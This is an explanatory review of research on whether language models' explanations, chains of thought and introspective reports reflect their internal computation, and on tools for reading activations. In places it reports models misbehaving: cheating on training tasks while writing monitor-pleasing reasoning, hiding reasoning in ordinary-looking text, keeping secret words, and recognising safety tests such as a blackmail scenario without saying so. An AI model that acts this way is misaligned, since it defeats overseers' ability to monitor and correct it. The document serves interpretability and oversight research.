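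For example, a model decides that a patient probably has heart disease and explains why. An observer sees the case and the decision, then predicts the model's decision on a second patient who differs in one or two respects. The observer makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy, and the normalised gain divides it by the largest improvement possible:

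normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the normalised gain is 0.3. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative value means it made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets about subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models acted as observers. Every tested model's explanations helped the observers predict its behaviour. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which removed 11% to 37% of the observers' errors. The result also held for chains of thought. This is substantial evidence that the reasons models give contain some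 information about their behaviour.

The normalised gain varied widely by task. It was 42.8% on diabetes cases and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which would kill the four men. But the misleading explanations didn't seem to reflect a general pattern of concealing prejudice, because in the income task they were linked to changes in education or occupation and not to changes in race, sex or age.

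Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this as a sign of privileged access, meaning a model can learn things about itself that outside observers can't. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Most of the improvement therefore needed no such access, only a reasonable account of why any model might give that answer.

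As with the radiologists in DARPA's programme, correct predictions don't prove that an explanation describes the real mechanism. Someone who believed Haiku's story about carrying would predict its answer to 47 + 38 correctly. An accurate explanation can also score below 100% because the model is inconsistent. For Qwen3-32B, the model's explanations produced a normalised gain of 35.6%, while an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have reached 77.8%. Inconsistency accounts for some of the shortfall but not most of it. All the main tests used questions with two possible answers, and it is still unclear how to apply the measure to free text.

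### Reasoning that has to be written down

A more general defence of chain of thought rests on how transformers work. Within one token's computation, information moves only upwards through a fixed number of layers. Later tokens can read what earlier ones computed, but a result that is ready only in the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow must therefore pass through the text. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a task requires such reasoning, a model has trouble hiding it from a reader. Barez and colleagues accept that the chain of thought can be the computation itself in such cases, and that these may include some kinds of serious misbehaviour, because they take planning.

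The experiments on difficulty fit this argument, which also helps explain the hint results. Copying a professor's answer takes hardly any reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write it down. But a model that leaves out a hint may still have to write out the steps of a complicated plan. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which chains of thought did reveal that models were cheating on their training tasks.

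But the argument shows only that information has to pass through the tokens, not that a person can read it there. Pfau and colleagues trained models that solved more problems when they could first write meaningless filler such as dots, so an improvement from extra text doesn't prove that the words carry the reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt, whom Young cites, showed that models can encode reasoning in text that looks ordinary. Training can also encourage concealment. When Baker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that a monitor found harmless, the models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to cheat.

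The argument also applies better to a model's steps than to its motives. A loan model may have to write out a long calculation of an applicant's debts, and every figure in it may affect the result. But the model might not need to write out the preference that made it treat one neighbourhood's debts more severely.

### How strong the case against chain of thought is

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's output unless someone checks it by other means. The evidence supports this, since chains of thought from many models omit known causes of the output, and a reader usually can't tell from the text when this has happened. They also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025, and found that 21.7% relied on it as a true account of the model's computation, either in their method or in a claim about safety. Among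 papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

Their wider claims are less secure. They suggest that transformers may be unable in principle to explain themselves faithfully, because many of their computations run in parallel while text is sequential. The direct evidence for this comes mostly from small models, and their own definition of faithfulness requires only the important causes, which a sequential text could list. The definition is also not entirely consistent, because it includes soundness (reasoning that follows correct standards), although they concede that a model can reason badly and report it accurately. Hint tests also don't measure how often ordinary explanations are false, since researchers choose hints that are influential and easy to leave out.

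They recommend matching each written step to activations, then altering those activations to see whether later steps change. For now, that is possible only on a small scale. In Young's test of 12 models, the median chain of thought ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, depending on the model, far longer than the prompts researchers had traced in Haiku.

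## Can a model observe its own internal states?

Anyone who had learned addition at school could have given Haiku's account of carrying the 1. A self-report would be more informative if it drew on privileged access to the model's own workings.

To show that it can observe its own internal states, a model has to describe itself better than an outside observer who has the same record of its behaviour. Its report also has to change when researchers change the internal state it describes. Otherwise, the model could be repeating a correct answer it has learned. For example, a model that has learned to call itself a transformer is correct, but it would produce the same output whatever was happening in its layers.

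In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) adds that the model must not have inferred its state by reading its own earlier output, and that the state must not influence the answer directly. For example, if researchers stimulate the concept of love and ask the model what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and continue with "love" only because that word has become more likely. Lindsey would count the answer as introspection only if the model had first internally represented the fact that it was thinking about love.

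### Planting a concept

Concept injection, the method Lindsey used, puts a known state into a model and then asks about it:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "constellations", and record the residual stream just before it replies. Subtract the average for other words. The difference is a vector v that stands for the concept.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
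3. On those trials, add the vector at one layer while the model reads the question and answers it, so that the activation h becomes h + αv. The number α sets the strength.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

A trial succeeds only if the model's answer is coherent, names the injected concept, and reports an injection before the model has written the word. The last condition excludes cases like one in which the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then changed its answer.

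Claude Opus 4.1, which did best along with Opus 4, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the nine released Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, although a true rate of up to about 3% could also produce that result. Success peaked when Lindsey injected the vector about two thirds of the way through the network. Weak injections usually went undetected, while strong ones made the model's output incoherent or dominated by the concept. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions when the correct answer was no. But when Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without describing the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

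Another experiment is more relevant to explaining a model's outputs. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. But the model was wrong when it said it had intended the word, because Lindsey had chosen it.

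### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported detecting an injection in 53.9% of usable answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither falsely reported one in a few dozen control runs. However, Qwen named the right concept no more than 13.9% of the time at any layer.

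When Qwen and Llama misidentified the injected concept, their most common guess was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses. A model that could partly read the concept should produce near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. They compare this to a well-known account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and invent the details.

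The controls also suggest that part of the detection rate comes from a general tendency to answer yes to strange questions. With the vector injected at a layer where detection worked well, Qwen answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it still answered yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself. At many other layers, it was just as likely to answer yes about an injection into a different model as about one into itself.

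In small models, injection can ruin the test by pushing the model towards "yes" whatever the question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, injection raised the score for "yes" by almost exactly the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or a plain falsehood (correlation 0.999). A fairer test is to ask the model which of several sentences the researchers disturbed, since a general push towards "yes" can't supply the answer. On such tests, models with 2 to 3 billion parameters did better than chance, but models with 1 billion did not.

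Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how the open model Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. By default, "gate" features in the later layers promote the answer "No". Features in the layers just after the injection respond to it and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on the same gates. Largely separate, later parts of the network identify the concept. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding, because many different injections can switch off the same gate, so its state carries little information about which concept was injected.

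Macar and colleagues took differences between pairs of easily detected concepts and found that, in 23.3% of pairs, the difference vector and its exact opposite both triggered detection. A single direction that pushes the model towards "yes" cannot be the whole mechanism, because opposite vectors would have opposite effects along it.

They also found that the ability comes from training after pretraining. The pretrained Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of real ones, so its answers did not show whether an injection had occurred. Another open model, OLMo, gained the ability after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after they had trained it on good answers alone. Training can also teach a model to deny internal states that it can detect. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in activation space that makes Gemma refuse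 requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

### Is an alarm the same as introspection?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that models detect injections but dispute what this means. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" is true exactly when "something is unusual" is true, so the model's answers can't show which one it is tracking. Singh et al. therefore added trials in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a word, but its activations are not altered.

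When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Gemma 3 27B claimed an injection in 48.5% of trials with an obsessive prompt but only 10.9% of trials with a real injection. When Singh and colleagues added prompt manipulation as a third choice, no model they tested could reliably tell it from an injection. In one version, Llama 3.1 70B classed 40.2% of real injections as injections and 37.6% as prompt manipulation.

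The two-choice result is less damaging than it looks, because a model that had just been told it was obsessed with sushi had no better option than to answer that someone had put a thought there. The three-choice result is harder to dismiss. But the best setting for Llama was layer 2 of 80, where adding a vector is similar to changing the input. Singh and colleagues also searched later layers, but they couldn't test the Claude models in which Lindsey found the effect in much later layers. Lindsey had also asked Claude models to copy a sentence and to name a concept injected while they read it, and they did both better than chance. So they can distinguish text from injected content to some extent, although that is easier than identifying the source of an anomaly.

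*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. In its task, the model must report where an injection was made, and an experiment that switches off a gate suggests that the model does not translate the disturbance directly into a position. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that components that detect anomalies also help models report signals from their own processing, so the mechanism may be useful for more than artificial injections.

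Singh and colleagues require more than a reliable report. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grew too large, and it would be reliable without representing anything about the model. Researchers have not settled whether models do more than follow such a rule. The more serious limit for explanation is that even a report based on real introspection would show only that something unusual happened, which does not explain why the model refused a loan.

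### Training a model to describe its computation

A model might give fuller reports if it had practice. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, used the results of interpretability experiments as training answers. They trained models on three kinds of question:

- What sort of text activates this feature? The researchers put the feature's vector into the question in place of a word, and the answer is a description such as "city names".
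- What would happen if one patched in this activation? For "Paris is the capital of", an activation from a sentence about Rome might change the answer from France to Italy.
- Would the answer change without this hint?

They then compared a model trained to explain itself with other models trained on the same answers. The table gives results for features of Llama 3.1 8B. The first score, out of 100, measures agreement with existing labels for features that were not in the training data. The second is a correlation, multiplied by 100, that measures how well a description of an ordinary activation predicts where in a text that activation will be strong.

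| Model giving the description | Features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with aligned activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B beats Qwen and a much larger Llama, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But the earlier Llama 3 8B does equally well. The larger Llama needs a learned translation because its residual stream has a different width, and it improves greatly when researchers first train that translation to match the two models' activations. Singh and colleagues argue that such an advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works with its own activations, whereas another model has to learn to translate them. The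 table supports this explanation. The ability to read a vector in familiar coordinates is useful, but it doesn't require a model to observe itself.

This objection doesn't cover the question about hints, which contains only text. On that question, Qwen3-8B gave exactly the right answer about itself 83.4% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same facts about Qwen, did so 58.1% of the time. On patching the scores were 64.0% and 54.1%. Qwen plausibly does well on hints by simulating itself, since it can compute what it would answer without the hint using the same weights it would use if the hint were removed. An outsider doesn't have those weights, so this is privileged access of a kind. But the model would only be running its usual computation again and reporting the result, as someone might find out whether they can still recite a poem by trying it.

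### Tests in which the outsider does as well

Self-simulation should help less with questions about behaviour that is harder to rerun. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour in realistic conversations. One example is whether renaming a function's parameters would stop a model from misdescribing the code. They used almost the same pair of models as Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and trained each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

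In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. When models were given records of their own past behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their later behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, reached 0.28. Models also did no better with their own record than with another model's. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise had Llama and Qwen explain themselves and each other, and found no consistent advantage for self-explanation. Success seemed to depend at least as much on the explainer's general ability as on whether it was explaining itself.

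The outsider can sometimes be far simpler than a language model. In one kind of experiment, researchers sort texts into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some examples, and ask it to sort new ones. Success does not by itself show that the model can monitor those activations, as it had seemed to. Singh and colleagues trained probes on only the embeddings of the words, before any layer had processed them, and the probes did as well as the model or better. When the researchers used groups unrelated to the texts' meaning, the model's accuracy fell to near the level of always guessing the larger group.

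The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It cites work by Binder and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. It also cites Song and colleagues, who found that models' judgements of whether a sentence was grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. A model's advantage in predicting itself seems to be largest when it can work out its answer on the spot, and small or absent when it has to know its general habits.

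### Descriptions that follow later changes

If a trained model has merely memorised facts about itself, its descriptions should go out of date when its behaviour changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, published in June 2026, tested this. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change without a hint, using answers that described the model as it was before training. They minimised

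loss = error in explanations + λ × change in ordinary behaviour

The penalty limited the drift in the model's behaviour but did not stop it. For example, on some questions the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, but the trained model answered B both times. The explanation in the training data was still that removing the hint changes the answer. Guo and colleagues looked at cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations and the model's explanation matched one of them. It matched the new behaviour in 79% of these cases. The figures were 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

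The model also learned answers to nonsense questions without being trained to explain them. It then correctly described the effect of hints on those answers 90.5% of the time, while a model that had not learned the answers performed only at chance. The result held when all the training explanations described Llama instead of Qwen, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

Guo and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism behind a model's answers and explanations by patching activations and comparing the effects on each. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across locations in the network. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations did not follow its new behaviour. Some correlation would arise anyway because each request for an explanation contains the original question, but the difference suggests that training linked the explanations more closely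 to the computation behind the answers.

This is good evidence that a trained report can depend on the model's present state rather than on a stored description. It doesn't contradict Karvonen and colleagues, because an outside model with records of the new behaviour might have predicted it equally well. Self-simulation could also explain the result, since retraining changes the weights that produce both the answer and the simulated answer. Even then, developers would not need to collect new explanations after every round of training. But Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, and the effect disappeared without the penalty.

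### Which self-reports have a known answer

Researchers have checked several kinds of self-report against internal facts that they had planted or measured. These facts include the presence, name and position of an injected concept, as well as learned preferences. Singh and colleagues describe a study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between products such as flats and refrigerators according to randomly chosen weights for price, size and other features. The model never saw these weights. Its later statements about how much each feature mattered had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights that actually drove its choices. Training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for other kinds of product. However, the model may have stored a fact about its preferences during training instead of observing them in operation.

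The known answers used to check a model's reports vary in accuracy. Researchers know exactly which vector they injected and what effect a patch had. The feature labels that Li and colleagues used are only approximate, and by one measure the trained models' descriptions predicted the features' activity slightly better than the labels did.

When Opus 4.1 correctly named an injected concept, it often added that the thought felt intense or artificial, or described an emotional response. Lindsey had no internal measurement to check these remarks against and warns that the model may have invented them.

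Researchers also haven't checked most of the kinds of reasons that people ordinarily ask for, and the limited evidence about untrained models is discouraging. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing a hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that removing the hint would change the answer about half the time. To check a loan model's stated reason, researchers would have to alter its representation of the neighbourhood and see whether the stated reason changed along with the decision.

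Training models to give such reasons in free text has had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on full explanations of their own behaviour, then asked other models to predict behaviour using the explanations the trained models wrote. These explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they made specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

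## Can activations be translated into words?

Researchers can copy an activation out of a model and translate it into words with a separate tool. This avoids relying on the model's own answers about itself, which may repeat something it learned in training. The simplest tool needs no training because it reuses W_U, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits.

The logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies W_U to the residual stream h at an earlier layer ℓ:

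logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

The highest-scoring words are those the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. Barez and colleagues note that early layers usually give a wide range of words, which narrows towards the final prediction in later layers.

The logit lens assumes that the middle layers represent a word the same way the last layer does. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and W_U scores "spider" by the first and "Texas" by the second. If a middle-layer activation is (0.2, 1), the logit lens ranks "Texas" first. But if later layers move the second number into the first position, the network will output "spider".

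A refinement called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer by training the readout to match the model's final prediction. This is useful for finding when the model settles on an answer but not for seeing the intermediate steps, because the correction tends to give the final answer even at a layer where the model is still computing something else.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), bases the correction on cause and effect. It measures how much a very small change in each number of h_ℓ would change each number in the final residual stream, at the same token t and at every later token t′. These rates form a matrix called the Jacobian. Averaging it over token positions and 1,000 texts gives the correction J_ℓ:

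J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. In the example, suppose raising either middle-layer number by 1 raises the other number in the final layer by an average of 0.8 and has no other effect. Then J_ℓ turns (0.2, 1) into (0.8, 0.16), and "spider" correctly ranks first.

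The average matters because a model may use its representation of spiders differently in each text, for example to supply a number of legs in one sentence. Across these uses, the representation tends to make the model write "spider" sooner or later, and the lens detects this shared tendency.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. They applied the lens at the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". The top words were "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, the top result was "edly", the next token to copy. Neither "nine" nor "seven" appeared in the model's output.

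In Sonnet 4.5, readouts are informative only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mostly show the next token.

### Concepts the model can report and reason with

A readout of a concept does not show that the model uses it. To test whether the model does, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of two words' directions in an activation and left the rest unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

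On 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers, before the model had computed the answer. This counts against the explanation that the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8", so that the swap changes the answer without changing any reasoning. If that were the case, both swaps should work at the same depth.

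A single swap, replacing "France" with "China", also changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 swaps gave the expected answer at normal strength and 101 did at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that had been weak in the lens before the swap.

These directions make up only a small part of what the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations formed by adding a few of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation that lies in this space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, a measure of how much activations differ from one another.

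That small part nevertheless has most of the influence on what the model reports. In the model's full representation of a concept, a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance lay in the J-space. The researchers asked the model to think of a member of a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping only the J-space part put the replacement among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest, scaled to the same strength. The contrast was similar but weaker when the model had to reason through an unspoken step, where 61% of swaps changed the answer for the J-space part and 28% for the rest.

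Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace because it is involved in both reporting and reasoning. The global workspace is a proposed hub in the human brain that makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

The tasks that bypass the J-space are just as important for explaining outputs. Given a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 had "Spanish" in its lens readouts whether it was naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it, or continuing the passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation remained fluent Spanish. So a word can appear in the lens without affecting the output. The output can also depend on information that doesn't appear in the lens. When the model continued a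 text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right length, but character counts appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked how long the lines were.

### Asking questions about an activation

The lens gives a list of words, which a person still has to interpret. "Spanish" could mean that the text is in Spanish or that the user has asked for a translation. A language model that takes activations as input can express such distinctions.

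An early method, Patchscopes, inserts the activation into an ordinary prompt, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". Researchers replace the model's activation at the question mark with the one they want to interpret, and the model continues the pattern by naming what that activation represents. The model wasn't trained to read activations this way, so its answers can be poor. A later method, LatentQA, trains a model on activations paired with questions and known answers.

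Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave such models much more varied training. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula scales v to the same length as h, so that activations from different layers have comparable strength. The oracle trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions to the model, such as what tone it had to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the point the activation came from. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one H100 chip.

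The researchers tested the oracles on models that withhold information. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle had not been trained on activations from these models. On one of three secret-keeping tasks, though, the researchers got better results without using activations, by beginning the user's message with words such as "The secret is" and letting the model finish the sentence.

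Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies vagueness as another fault. It proposes giving the oracle activations from several layers and tokens, and training it on text that the model itself produced. Questions also contain hints, so an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can give a plausible yes or no without reading anything from the activation.

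### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method, published in May 2026, works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it rebuilds each activation from a passage of English instead of a list of features. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives an activation h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R reads only the description and produces an activation. Training minimises the error

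loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z = V(h)

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation h̄. If that error is 0.5 and the autoencoder's is 0.15, the fraction explained is 0.7.

A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it first receives a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many truncated texts and lists what a language model would need to keep track of at the point where each one stops. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After the warm start alone, the reconstructions explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

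Reinforcement learning then improves both parts. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each is rewarded according to how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. If one description leads to an error of 0.2 and another to an error of 0.4, training makes the first more likely. The reconstructor also learns to rebuild activations more accurately from the descriptions. The verbaliser is penalised for drifting too far from how it wrote before, which helps keep the text readable. After training, the autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

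This procedure rewards a description if the other half of the system can rebuild the activation from it, whether or not the description is true. The descriptions still became more informative on tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

### A wrong language and an edited rhyme

The most convincing use of the method produced a checkable finding about why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one Russian case, the descriptions of the model's activations indicated that it was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before the prompt mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. In five conversations, each involving a switch to a different language, the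 descriptions mentioned that language long before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to detect signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. It is hard to think of a question to an activation oracle that would have led them to this problem.

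The reconstructor also makes it possible to test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about a carrot, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned the rhyme "rabbit", and gave it to Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. If Δ is the edited activation minus the unedited one, the change to the model's own activation h was

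h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding "mouse" to a description might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse", so the researchers also tried an edit that did not name the desired output. A line of code in the prompt rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, which is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the behaviour was fragile, and it did not appear when the researchers tried the same prompt through Anthropic's public interface.

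### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Developers test models before release by putting them in situations where they could misbehave. A model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves well for that reason, the test shows little about how it will behave in use. Reading the chain of thought reveals evaluation awareness only when the model writes there that it may be in a test.

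One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail after it reads company emails revealing that someone plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the person and didn't mention a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to Sonnet 4.5 and found "fake" and "fictional" among the readouts while the model was still reading a similar scenario. Suppressing the directions for such words changed how the model behaved. When an auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results, the model ignored them without comment, but the readouts on those results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so it had apparently recognised an attempt to manipulate it.

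To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a language model grade the descriptions. A response counted as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses did so on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never mentioned being tested. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

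Nobody can directly check whether a model thinks it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. It rose when they added a vector representing being tested to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it. When they made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

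These checks show that the measure responds to something related to testing, but they don't fully separate a model recognising that it is being tested from one recognising text that resembles a test. The two false alarms were cases of test-like text, and so perhaps was a description that identified a task as belonging to SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark. Rewriting a prompt to sound natural doesn't fully separate the two either, because it also removes the style of a benchmark question. The percentages are not reliable estimates of how often a model is aware. If the grader wrongly flagged only one description in a thousand, about 5% of responses would count as aware by mistake, because each response has 50 descriptions and one flag is enough. The measure can also miss real awareness. On the blackmail test it was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it was being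 tested, probably because the sampled tokens seldom fell on the relevant part of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare one evaluation or condition with another.

### Details the verbaliser makes up

The descriptions contain many plainly false statements. The description of the couplet quoted an introduction that was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle the text did not mention. These are confabulations, fluent statements with no basis in the model's state. Their frequency stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

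Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text, which are easy to verify, and found several signs of reliability. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that reappeared at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but this difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The descriptions also generally agreed with the features that sparse autoencoders found in the same activations.

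It is less clear whether these signs apply to claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which cannot be checked against any text. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations, so a systematic mistake could also appear at all of them. In one case, the researchers had an independent check. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. An attribution graph showed the same thing, with a feature for numbers ending in 91 already active while the model read the question.

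A description that allows an activation to be reconstructed well may still not explain it, a problem reflected in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system, by Chalnev, whose descriptions could be used to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better, so the descriptions left out information that was easy to read.

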